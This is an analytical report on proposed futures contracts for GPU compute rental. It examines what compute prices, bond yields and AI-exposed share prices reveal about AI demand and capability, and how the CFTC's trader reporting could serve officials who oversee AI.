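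### The rules on confidential information

US law gives companies more freedom to trade commodities on their own secret information than to trade shares on it. A company's directors and employees owe a duty to its shareholders, so if they know something important that the public doesn't, they must disclose it before trading the company's shares. The same applies to the company when it buys back its own shares. The law also punishes outsiders who trade on a secret that somebody trusted them to keep, which lawyers call misappropriation.

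Buying a compute future doesn't make someone a shareholder, so the first duty doesn't arise. Commodity markets exist partly so that firms can act on what they know about their own business. A grain merchant may sell futures because its silos are full, and an AI company could buy compute futures because it is about to train a much larger model.

Trading on misappropriated information is illegal in futures markets. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC more power to police deception, and the agency's Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, follows the wording of the main insider-trading rule for shares. When it adopted the rule, the CFTC explained that traders have no general obligation to disclose what they know and that firms may keep trading on information they obtain lawfully. The rule forbids trading on information in breach of a duty to its owner, or on information that the trader obtained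 by deception. In the first case of this kind, in 2015, the CFTC found that Arya Motazedi, a gasoline trader, had used his employer's trading plans to trade ahead of it in his own accounts. He agreed to pay a $100,000 penalty and about $217,000 in restitution.

So an AI company may generally trade on its own training plans, but an engineer who works there may not trade on them for a personal account. Outside experts who test a model before its release usually face the same restriction as the engineer. A cloud provider may trade on its own occupancy figures, but trading on a customer's confidential plans may break the rule, depending on what it promised the customer. Dodd-Frank also restricts trading on confidential government information. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after a star of *Trading Places*, a 1983 film whose plot involves a stolen forecast of the orange crop. The rule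 would stop officials from trading on what AI companies tell them in confidence.

These rules keep some knowledge out of the price. Looser rules would let in more, but hedgers who kept losing money to insiders would leave, and their trading matters more to the market than any one engineer's opinion.

### Long-term interest rates

Other financial markets have been trading throughout the AI boom, and economists have tried to work out from them what investors expect. The most ambitious attempt is by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, first in an online essay and then in a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Their subject is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. They start from a standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation:

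r = ρ + σg

Here g is the growth rate of the economy, σ measures how much people want to smooth their spending over time, and ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, including for the chance that they will die. People who expect to be much richer later, or who expect AI to kill everyone, have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

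The 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6 per cent at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or bond investors were badly wrong. To support the theory that real rates rise when investors expect faster growth, they used inflation-linked bonds from four countries, where real rates tended to be higher before periods of faster growth. The later paper added inflation forecasts covering 89 countries. The bond evidence is weaker than it looks because the data points overlap and the four countries tend to grow together.

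By 31 March 2026 the 30-year real rate had reached 2.75 per cent, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin thought the probable cause was the central bank's fight against inflation. He still thought the rate ruled out the possibility that investors confidently expected 30 per cent growth soon, but he said it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5 per cent growth instead of 2 or 3. Interest rates are so coarse a measure that a forecaster can learn almost nothing from them about the next two or three years.

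The theory is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings new goods that people badly want, a dollar may be worth more to them later than today, so they would save more. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model that separates people who gain from AI from people who don't. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent. The people whose savings set the price of safe bonds expect AI to leave them worse off, so they save more.

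### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) looks at changes in interest rates instead of their level. It measures how yields on US government bonds moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the interest rate an investor earns by buying it at today's price. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and they were still lower six weeks after the release.

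A lot of other news moved bonds in those years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the falls. In one test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year, and counted how often these produced movements as large. In another, they kept the real dates and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days in either direction.

They also used Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, to divide the releases into two groups. The median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which they took as good news about the pace of progress, and later around the other 13. The table gives the probability of seeing movements this large if releases had no effect, adjusted for the number of bonds tested, so lower figures are stronger evidence. The windows run for 15 or 30 trading days on each side of a release.

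| Releases | Random dates, 15 days | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted data, 15 days | Shifted data, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence for the good-news releases is fairly strong over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one. The result held when any single release was removed, but removing certain sets of two or three made it statistically insignificant. Yields also started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Outside experts had early access to some of the models, so information may have leaked into prices, but something other than the release could also have caused the early fall.

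According to Chow and colleagues, news of AI progress should raise bond yields, whether investors expect riches or extinction. Here it lowered them, which is a problem for anyone who hoped to read AI forecasts from bonds. Using a simple model of the same general kind, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited plenty, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, those figures add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, which is hard to believe.

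Maresca's model offers one explanation for the fall in yields. Another is that AI makes the rich richer, and they save much of what they gain, which pushes rates down. A third is that AI improves the US government's finances and makes its bonds safer, but the cost of insuring against a US default showed no matching pattern. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Bond investors seem to react to AI news, but an official who saw yields fall would not know whether investors had become more or less optimistic about growth.

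### Shares in AI companies

Share prices are a less direct source than they seem, because they reflect interest rates and risk as well as expected profits. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today, and that fear of extinction would also lower share prices.

Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, compared share prices with actual use of AI, using records from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2 per cent of the world's AI tokens, and processed 380 trillion of them from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers combined weekly growth in tokens, spending and users into a single measure, then ranked companies by how closely their shares moved with it. Shares in the most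 exposed fifth went on to earn 0.604 percentage points a week more than shares in the least exposed fifth. The July version of the study, *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026), had put the gap at 0.641 points.

The gap shrank to 0.350 points after an adjustment for the general rise in semiconductor shares, and to 0.343 points when weeks with major model releases were excluded, but it remained statistically significant in both cases. The sample is short, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more technical than most users of AI.

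Even so, a gap of 0.6 points a week adds up to more than 30 per cent a year. If investors had foreseen the growth of AI use in early 2024, they would have bid up the exposed shares at once, and the later gap would have been much smaller. Borri and colleagues accept that the gap may have arisen because investors changed their expectations during the period, though it may also be a reward for risk. If changing expectations explain the gap, share prices at the start of 2024 forecast AI demand poorly, even though thousands of analysts follow these companies.

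Share prices can also be high for reasons other than high expected profits. In *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), investors buy AI shares as insurance against a small chance that AI suddenly improves and most of the gain goes to people who own private AI companies. Total consumption rises by half in that event, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25 per cent less. With the risk aversion that Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. In the calibration, the dividends of AI shares roughly triple when this happens, while those of other shares rise by a fifth. If the chance of such an event is 1 per cent a year, AI shares cost about twice as much as other shares for each dollar of dividends. The possibility of extinction reduces the difference, because the insurance is worthless if nobody survives.

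Investors who fear AI have a reason to buy AI shares. The argument does not depend on the numbers, which are illustrative assumptions. Chen had AI agents write everything except the preface, where he notes some errors, including a faulty proposition in a later extension of the model.

Andrews and Farboodi also applied their method to Nvidia, whose share price is the closest thing to a price of compute. They found no consistent movement in the price around model releases, but Nvidia's shares swing so much that a sample of 30 dates could easily miss a small effect. Borri and colleagues did find that shares in highly exposed companies beat those in the least exposed by 1.7 per cent over the five days around major releases. Their comparison removes movements common to all shares, which makes small effects easier to see.

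### Forecasting contests and prediction markets

No published study appears to have scored real-money prediction markets on AI questions as a group. The closest evidence comes from contests that pay for accurate forecasts, where forecasters underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, sponsored a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The forecasters expected the best AI score on MATH, a set of school competition problems, to reach about 13 per cent by mid-2022, but it reached about 50 per cent. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

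Those two striking misses, both about mathematics, don't establish a general record, but they do show that rewarding accuracy isn't enough if the people who know most about the next model don't take part.

Crowd forecasts also fit poorly with bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi report that the Metaculus probability of human-level AI by 2040 has been above 95 per cent since late 2023. Either human-level AI will not bring explosive growth within the life of a 30-year bond, or Metaculus forecasters, bond investors or both are wrong, or the theory that connects interest rates to growth is wrong.

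Kalshi's contracts on chip prices should provide better evidence. They pay out weekly and monthly, based on a published figure, so researchers could soon check how often events priced at 70 per cent happened.

### What compute futures could add

Economists disagree about whether good news for AI should raise or lower bond prices. Compute futures would avoid that problem because their payout depends on the cost of something AI companies have to use. If traders come to expect more demand for AI next year, the price of futures for next year should rise, other things being equal. That price would not depend on how people save, how wealth is divided or whether humanity survives until a 30-year bond matures.

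Compute futures would also tie traders' expectations to dates. A share is a claim on profits for as long as the company lasts, so a rise in its price could reflect expected profits next quarter or in the 2040s. CME's contracts would have a separate price for each month up to three years ahead. If enough people traded the later months, an official could see whether traders expected demand to jump in the spring or a year later. Forecasters could also compare each price with the rent that followed, much sooner than they could check a forecast about 2040.

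Researchers could repeat Andrews and Farboodi's test on these prices. Sixteen of the model releases they studied were in 2025. At the 35 per cent yearly volatility that the preprint on compute contracts gives for H100 rents, prices typically move by about 12 per cent in 30 trading days, even without a model release. Averaging over 16 releases would cut that to about 3 per cent, so a typical release would have to move the price by about 6 per cent for a year of data to reveal the effect. Over five days, a move of about 2.5 per cent would be enough. The true thresholds would be somewhat higher, because companies often release models within days of each other, which makes the periods overlap.

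## What compute prices say about AI demand and capability

Officials who follow AI want to know how quickly its use is growing and what future models will be able to do. A futures market would provide only the price of compute, which is separate from the amount in use and the capability of the models that run on it.

### Separating demand from supply

Let D be the change in the amount of compute buyers would use if the price stayed the same, and S the change in the amount owners would offer at that price. Economists measure such changes in natural logarithms, in which 0.20 is a rise of about 22 per cent and −0.20 a fall of about 18 per cent. When the price changes by P, buyers change their use by D − e_d × P and owners change their offer by S + e_s × P. The elasticities e_d and e_s measure how strongly each side responds to price. Every rented hour has a renter and an owner, so the two changes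 must be equal, which gives

P = (D − S) / (e_d + e_s)

In the table, e_d is 0.8 and e_s is 0.2, so they sum to 1.

| What happened | Demand shift | Supply shift | Price | Compute in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand surged and builders partly kept up | +0.50 | +0.30 | +22% | +40% |
| Demand was flat and owners withdrew chips | 0 | −0.20 | +22% | −15% |
| Demand fell and supply fell further | −0.10 | −0.30 | +22% | −23% |

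Someone who saw only the price could not tell these cases apart. In the last one, the price rises by a fifth while interest in AI declines.

The elasticities are uncertain too. Cryptocurrency miners created a small natural experiment on Vast.ai by raising demand for reasons unrelated to AI. The share of the cheaper machines in use rose from about 57 to 94 per cent, while their median price rose by 38 per cent. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* calls this near-unit elasticity, but it compares a rise of about 37 percentage points in the share in use with a 38 per cent rise in price. The number of machines in use rose by 65 per cent, which implies an e_s of about 1.6.

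Owners could respond that strongly because many of their machines were idle. When every chip is busy, e_s is close to zero until new ones arrive. With e_d at 0.8, a demand shift of 0.50 would raise the price by 23 per cent in a market with that many idle machines and by 87 per cent in one with none. The size of a price rise therefore depends heavily on how much capacity was idle beforehand.

An estimate of how much compute is in use would remove much of the ambiguity. If Q is the change in use, then the change in demand is D = Q + e_d × P, so a forecaster who knows Q and P has to guess only one elasticity, e_d, to estimate D.

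### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

Renting an H100 cost $8 an hour in 2023, if a customer could get one, and by October 2024 seven resale markets offered it for under $2 (Cheah, 2024, *$2 H100s*). The decline continued more slowly after that, with Silicon Data's index falling from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025 (Crosley, 2025, *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*).

New supply was probably the main cause of the long fall, but part of demand also shrank. Cheah adds that companies resold reserved compute they no longer needed, that many developers were adapting open models, which takes far less compute than training new ones, and that fewer start-ups were training large models from scratch. The B200, which arrived from late 2024, put further pressure on the prices of older chips. According to TrendForce, hyperscalers kept their rates largely unchanged while smaller competitors cut theirs.

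In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones and had apparently cost little to train. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day, as investors feared that better algorithms would reduce the need for chips. Rental prices gave little support to that fear at first, as SemiAnalysis reported at the end of the month that Amazon's H100 prices had risen in many regions. But by 26 March, *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025) described a rental market that had cooled. Rents had been falling before R1's release and were lower again by June, and the published figures are too sparse to show whether the release had any lasting effect.

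The one-year rate for renting an H100 fell to a low of $1.70 in October 2025, then rose by almost 40 per cent in five months. Most people in the industry had expected rents to keep dropping as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, arrived in volume. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to AI agents, which carry out long tasks by calling a model many times. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion to more than $25 billion in about a quarter. Image and video generation also used more compute, and AI laboratories renewed their contracts for old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

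Supply tightened at the same time. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. Demand probably did more than memory to raise rents, because a memory shortage alone would not explain why AI companies' revenue grew so fast. AI demand was also driving up the price of memory, so the two causes are not independent. Power and data centre space were scarce, but there is no sign that either changed suddenly that winter, so their scarcity better explains why supply responded slowly than why rents started rising.

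The B200's price then moved much more sharply. The Next Web's *ICE plans compute futures contracts* reports that it rose 48 per cent on Ornn's index, from $2.75 in mid-February 2026 to $4.08 in mid-April. But the same index stood at $2.31 in early March, so the price seems to have fallen by 16 per cent and then risen by 77 per cent, and the often-quoted 48 per cent depends on the starting date.

Ornn's B200 index fell 31 per cent in three weeks, from a peak of $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 by 21 June, according to the Miami Herald. A wave of new chips probably did not cause the fall, because customers had already booked all the capacity due to open until August or September. Part of the peak may be an artefact of the index, since Ornn's H100 index also spiked in May while Silicon Data's rose only gently.

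Rents recovered to new highs in late July. According to Dune, a data platform, Ornn's B200 index fell by 13 per cent between 20 July and 17 August, while its price for the H200, the chip between the H100 and B200, was the same at the end of the period as at the start. By 17 August, Kalshi's contracts implied an H100 rate of about $2.75, compared with $1.70 in March.

The evidence for November is contradictory. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reported that Silicon Data's B200 spot price averaged 28 per cent more than in May, while prices for older chips such as the H100 and A100 rose less. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's implied rate at $9.52 on 28 November, far above anything on Ornn's index in the spring. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply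 in the same weeks.

Some of that supply came from customers. Brokers told The Information that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to offload rented servers they did not need. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour after Anthropic handed back chips. He expects US limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips to free up more capacity. A price drop that began in late November would barely show in that month's average, which may explain part of the disagreement.

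### Did rents lead or follow capability?

The Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale and is the most useful series to compare with compute rents. In 2025, Epoch found that the best score had begun to rise almost twice as fast around April 2024. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, set a record of 174, above the earlier trend.

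| Period | Rents | Likeliest main cause | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to October 2024 | H100 fell from about $8 to as little as $2 | New chips and resold reservations | Epoch's index sped up around April 2024 |
| October 2024 to October 2025 | H100 fell more slowly | More supply and newer chips | Index rose by about 14 points a year |
| October 2025 to May 2026 | H100 one-year rate rose from $1.70; B200 reached $6.11 | Demand for agents, with a memory shortage | Agents became widely useful around December |
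| June to August 2026 | B200 swung by up to a third | Unclear | Index kept rising |
| November 2026 | B200 above its May level, but reports of falling rents | Customers giving up surplus chips | Record index score |

H100 rents did not reflect the acceleration in AI progress in 2024 at all. Anyone who used them to measure progress would have concluded that it was slowing.

The winter of 2025–26 is the best evidence for a connection between compute prices and AI capability. According to SemiAnalysis, agents began to work well in December 2025. One-year H100 rates had reached their low two months earlier, but the low could not serve as a warning at the time, because it was visible only afterwards and most observers in October still expected rents to fall. Rates passed $2 per GPU-hour in late January and rose by another 15 to 20 per cent by the second half of February. Customers could already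 see what agents did by then, so the price followed the change in capability. Posted on-demand rates, which CME's contracts would settle on, rose even later. In November 2026, by contrast, rents seem to have started falling within weeks of a record score.

These are only a few episodes, and Epoch's index is an imperfect measure of what customers pay for. A modest gain in benchmark scores can sharply increase demand if it makes a model reliable enough for a new kind of work, while a larger gain elsewhere may attract few new users. Rents could therefore reflect changes in usefulness that a benchmark index would not show.

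The amount of compute doesn't determine capability either. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Capability improved faster even as growth in supply slowed.

### Why price and capability come apart

Better algorithms can raise or lower demand for compute. Suppose a new method lets a chip do twice as many tasks per hour, the chip's rent stays the same, and providers pass on the whole saving, so the price of a task halves. If customers then buy 41 per cent more tasks, an elasticity of 0.5, they need 29 per cent fewer GPU-hours. At an elasticity of 1, they buy twice as many tasks and need the same number of hours. At 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many and need 41 per cent more hours. The last case is the Jevons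 paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who saw that people burned more coal as they learned to use it more efficiently.

*AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) shows that token prices and compute rents moved in opposite directions in 2026. Companies used far more AI, but their spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the business payments company Ramp, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending fastest because a fairly cheap model could do much of the work.

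Token prices can fall while chip rents rise for more than one reason. In Xing's model, the cost of a token is the cost of energy divided by the efficiency of the hardware and of the algorithm. Similarly, the rental cost of a token is the chip's hourly rent divided by the number of tokens it produces per hour. If rents rise by 28 per cent while hourly output triples, each token costs 57 per cent less to make. But Phillips attributes cheaper tokens mainly to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war lowers what customers pay without reducing the compute each token needs, so it increases demand for chips at any elasticity above zero, whereas an efficiency gain does so only at an elasticity above 1. An official who saw tokens getting cheaper and rents rising could not tell from those two prices whether algorithms had improved.

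Many of the most important chips never reach the rental market. Google trains its models largely on chips it designs itself, and no rental index records what they would have cost. Labs that rent usually sign four- or five-year contracts for blocks of 24,000 to 48,000 of the newest chips or more, according to SemiAnalysis. These deals make up a very large share of neocloud rentals. A lab can therefore train its next model on hardware whose price it fixed years ago, without affecting this month's index.

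The laboratories affect public rents mostly when they need a little more compute than they reserved or have some left over. In early 2026 they rented on shorter contracts to supplement their big clusters, and rents rose. Anthropic returned chips in the same month that its new model set Epoch's record. No reason for the return has been published, but the timing suggests that falling rents don't necessarily mean slower AI progress.

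Compute prices also reflect advances made inside a lab only after a delay. A company may use a new model internally for months, and customers need time to adopt it after release. Their demand then fills spare capacity before providers raise prices. On-demand providers usually set a fixed price and change it only occasionally, when their machines are nearly full or too many are idle. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share of machines in use a better short-term measure of demand for on-demand compute than the price. Futures could shorten the delay if traders anticipated the new demand, but the people best placed to anticipate it are mostly unable or unwilling to trade.

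### Where a forward curve fits in AI forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress start from compute. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model, then projected when somebody could afford it. She assumed that spending would grow, algorithms would improve, and computation per dollar would double about every two and a half years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) modelled the length of tasks AI can complete as growing in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its compute, it found that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability seven years later than a simple trend implied. Other forecasts, including Epoch AI's, estimate how many chips factories can make and how much power data centres can get.

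Forecasters could use a forward curve instead of an assumed compute price for the next three years. Smooth trends in hardware cost are a poor guide to rents over such a period. On Cotra's trend, the cost of a given computation would have fallen about 11 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026, but the one-year H100 rental rate rose 38 per cent.

Even a large price move, though, matters little for a forecast of capability. A laboratory that spends $1 billion gets 400 million GPU-hours at $2.50 an hour and 286 million at $3.50. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, so this 40 per cent price rise would set the laboratory back by less than three months of growth at that rate. The higher price might even accompany faster progress if it came from laboratories competing to train larger models.

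The curve would be more useful for forecasting spending. Suppose a forecaster expects compute in use to grow 2.5-fold over the next year, in line with Epoch's estimate for chip sales. The table combines that forecast with two possible changes in the futures price, adjusted for the chip's age and the risk premium, with e_d again set at 0.8.

| Expected change in price | Implied growth in demand | Implied growth in spending on compute |
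|---|---|---|
| −18% | 2.1-fold | 2.0-fold |
| +22% | 2.9-fold | 3.1-fold |

Most of the growth in either row comes from the estimate of quantity, which is then adjusted for price. The calculation also applies the on-demand price to all compute, although most compute is sold at private prices or not sold at all. Still, it could help check a company's revenue projections. If AI companies predicted that demand would quadruple and the futures price implied that it would less than triple, either the projections or the forecast of new chips would need to be rechecked.

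### Prices that could be more informative

The price gap between chip generations filters out some causes that affect all chips alike. On Ornn's index, the B200 cost $0.28 more per hour than the H200 in November 2025 and $1.80 more in April 2026. A widening gap suggests that customers want what only the newer chip does well, such as running models that need a lot of memory. It could also mean that new chips are arriving late, so the gap is best read alongside Nvidia's shipment figures. The gap is also noisy. In the week to 28 November 2026, the B200's implied price rose by 4.7 per cent while the B300's fell by 5.7 per cent.

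The prices of contracts of different lengths already give some idea of how long a shortage will last. According to TMTPost, Silicon Data's spot rate for the B200 rose by 28 per cent between May and November, its 12-month rate by 22 per cent and its 24-month rate by 14 per cent. If all three had started level, the price of the second year alone would have risen by only about 6 per cent. Customers and providers seem to have expected most of the rise to fade, though the premium in each contract may also have changed. SemiAnalysis considers the one-year rate the most sensitive measure of a tightening market, because it reflects demand from customers outside the big laboratories and the overflow from large buyers.

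Option prices would show how likely traders think an extreme price is. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a future at a fixed price, so it is valuable only if the future's price might rise above that level. The prices of options at several levels would show, for instance, whether traders' estimate of the chance of B200 rents doubling had risen from 5 to 15 per cent, even if their average forecast had not moved. Options may be the best way for a market to reflect a small chance of a sudden leap in AI, but rents could also double if a war cut off chip production in Taiwan. Options would also need an active futures market. Kalshi's event contracts already provide a cruder version of this information.

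Token prices would add information about the customer's side of the market. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* gives a daily blended price per million tokens across leading closed models and open-weight ones. Futures on such a price, combined with GPU futures, would show whether traders expected the gap between token and GPU prices to widen, though that gap would reflect both efficiency and profit margins. The comparison also requires tokens of similar quality, and Xing notes that providers of equally capable models may charge prices more than ten times apart.

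Memory and power prices could help identify supply shocks. The Next Web reports that Architect and Ornn planned perpetual futures on memory as well as GPUs. If GPU rents and memory prices rose together while token prices and AI companies' revenue stayed flat, a memory shortage would be a likelier cause than growing demand for AI. A memory contract would need to track the type of memory AI servers use, but the memory index on Silicon Data's site covers GDDR6, which is used mainly in graphics cards for gaming and workstations.

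Electricity already has active futures markets, but the price of power has little direct effect on GPU rents. An H100 with its share of the server and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, which at $60 per megawatt-hour comes to around eight cents an hour. Doubling the price of power would add about eight cents to an hourly rent of more than $2. Power constrains AI mostly when a data centre cannot get a grid connection, and the waiting time for a connection is a better indicator of that constraint than any electricity price.

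### How to test the curve

The forward curve is useful to a forecaster only if it improves on the predictions people could make without it. A futures price may correlate strongly with AI revenue a year later and still add nothing if today's compute rental prices and the companies' published spending plans predict revenue just as well.

A test could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the outcomes in advance: Epoch AI's estimate of installed compute, the combined revenue of a fixed list of AI companies and neoclouds, and the best score on Epoch's Capabilities Index, each 6 and 12 months ahead.
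2. Every quarter, make a baseline forecast of each outcome from its past trend, current rents, the share of chips in use, chip orders and companies' spending plans.
3. Make a second forecast that adds the futures prices for the matching months, with a rule for the chip's age set before the test begins. Use only months in which contracts really traded.
4. Save the data as they stood on the day, since index makers and Epoch revise past figures.
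5. Compare the errors of the two forecasts once the outcomes are known, and check whether the curve also predicted rents better than a no-change forecast did.

Checking whether the futures curve predicts rents guards against chance results. If the curve could not predict the rental price its contracts settle on but appeared to predict benchmark scores, the match with benchmark scores would probably be a coincidence.

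The main difficulty is the small number of observations. If the curve's signal had a correlation of 0.5 with the errors of the baseline forecast, which would be impressive, a researcher would need about 29 independent observations, or roughly seven years of quarterly data, for a good chance of detecting it. At a correlation of 0.3, it would take about 21 years. Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter overlap, so testing those would take longer still. The chips and the market would change several times over such periods.

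An experiment with human forecasters would be faster. The organisers could write a few hundred questions about AI spending, chip supply, revenue and benchmark scores over the next year, and show the forward curve to a randomly chosen half of the forecasters on each question. The difference in accuracy between the groups would measure how much the curve added to what the forecasters already knew. The same surprises would affect many questions about the same year, so a few hundred questions would provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones. The organisers would have to repeat the experiment over several years to be confident in the result.

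Researchers could run a trial before CME futures begin trading, using the H100 rates that SemiAnalysis has tracked since 2023 for contracts of three months to five years. These rates imply forward prices in the same way as Silicon Data's curve. The trial would cover about 12 quarters, which is only enough to detect a correlation of around 0.7 or more. Forward prices are most likely to help forecast spending on compute, because price is a component of spending. They are least likely to help forecast capability, given how rents behaved in 2024.

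## How overseers could use the market

A futures market would give officials who oversee AI two kinds of information. Prices would be public. The CFTC would also receive a daily record of which traders hold large positions, though the law keeps most of that record confidential.

### What the CFTC collects

Exchanges report to the CFTC each day on the positions of their clearing members, the firms that deal directly with the clearing house. These totals do not identify the traders behind them, because a clearing member's customer account can belong to one trader or to hundreds. Brokers and clearing members therefore also file a daily report on every trader whose position in any one expiry month reaches a set level. The report covers the trader's positions in all expiry months, whatever their size. According to the CFTC, the positions in these reports usually make up 70 to 90 per cent of a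 market's open interest.

The reporting level ranges from 25 contracts to more than 1,000, depending partly on the size of the market. Twenty-five of CME's planned contracts would cover 18,250 GPU-hours, worth about $46,000 at $2.50 an hour, so in a small new market the CFTC could see the positions of fairly small traders.

A trader that reaches the reporting level may have to file the CFTC's Form 40, which covers who controls the account, the owner's business and whether the account hedges. Failing to file the form or lying on it can be illegal. CFTC staff use the forms to combine accounts under common control. According to 金融界, citing a Bloomberg report, DRW plans to trade compute futures through three teams, and the CFTC could treat those teams as one trader. Large traders must also keep records of their dealings in the underlying commodity and hand them over on request. For a neocloud,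 those records would presumably include its rental contracts.

The CFTC publishes a weekly public summary, the Commitments of Traders report, usually on Friday afternoon with figures for the previous Tuesday. The CFTC's *Commitments of Traders (COT) Reports Descriptions* explains that a market appears only if at least 20 traders hold positions at or above the reporting level. The report for physical commodities sorts these traders into four classes: firms that produce or use the commodity, swap dealers, money managers and everyone else. One version also gives the share of open interest held by the four and eight largest traders.

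The summary could help forecasters estimate the risk premium. Neoclouds and AI companies would probably fall into the same class, but the report separates that class's purchases from its sales. If commercial firms had sold far more than they had bought, a forecaster would have some reason to think the futures price was below the rent traders expected. This evidence would be rough. The public report for a market like this combines all expiry months, so it would not show who held contracts with distant expiries. The CFTC's *Disaggregated Explanatory Notes* also say that staff classify traders, not trades, so a neocloud's bets on rising rents would appear beside the purchases of companies protecting themselves against higher rents.

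### Who else could see the positions

Section 8 of the Commodity Exchange Act bars the CFTC from publishing a person's positions or trade secrets except in limited circumstances. The CFTC may give such information to another federal agency that requests it while acting within its own jurisdiction, but that agency may then disclose it only in certain legal proceedings. The CFTC may also share the information with state and foreign agencies that request it, if it is satisfied that they will protect the information.

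The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, could make a good case for seeing particular positions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, would have a weaker case because it does not regulate anyone. The CFTC may refuse either request.

Sharing totals would be easier and has a precedent. Since the 1980s the CFTC has sent banking authorities a monthly table of banks' combined futures positions, according to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*, and it has published the table since the late 1990s. A similar table could show the combined positions of neoclouds, hyperscalers and AI laboratories. But the bank table covers only markets in which at least five banks hold reportable positions, and five AI laboratories may never trade compute futures.

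The CFTC would also be an unusual partner for AI overseers, because its chairman, Michael Selig, presents compute futures as a way to win the AI race, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives* (2026). Yet a market abroad would be less useful to overseers, since US officials might still see its prices but would lose the daily reports on who was trading. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the CFTC that without a US market, price discovery could move to scattered or offshore venues, 金融界 reports.

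### Early warning of rising demand

The most obvious use of the futures price is as an early warning. If traders expect demand for compute to surge next year, officials could learn of it in time to hire model testers or question the laboratories about their plans. For this to work, contracts for delivery six to eighteen months ahead must be actively traded, and officials must adjust the price for the chip's age and the risk premium.

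Suppose officials investigate whenever the price of a year-ahead B200 contract rises by more than 20 per cent within a month. If that price were as volatile as H100 rents, at about 35 per cent a year, chance alone would trigger an investigation in roughly one month out of 28. Suppose also that real surges begin once every two years and this rule catches half of them. Over four years, officials would catch one surge, miss another and have one or two false alarms.

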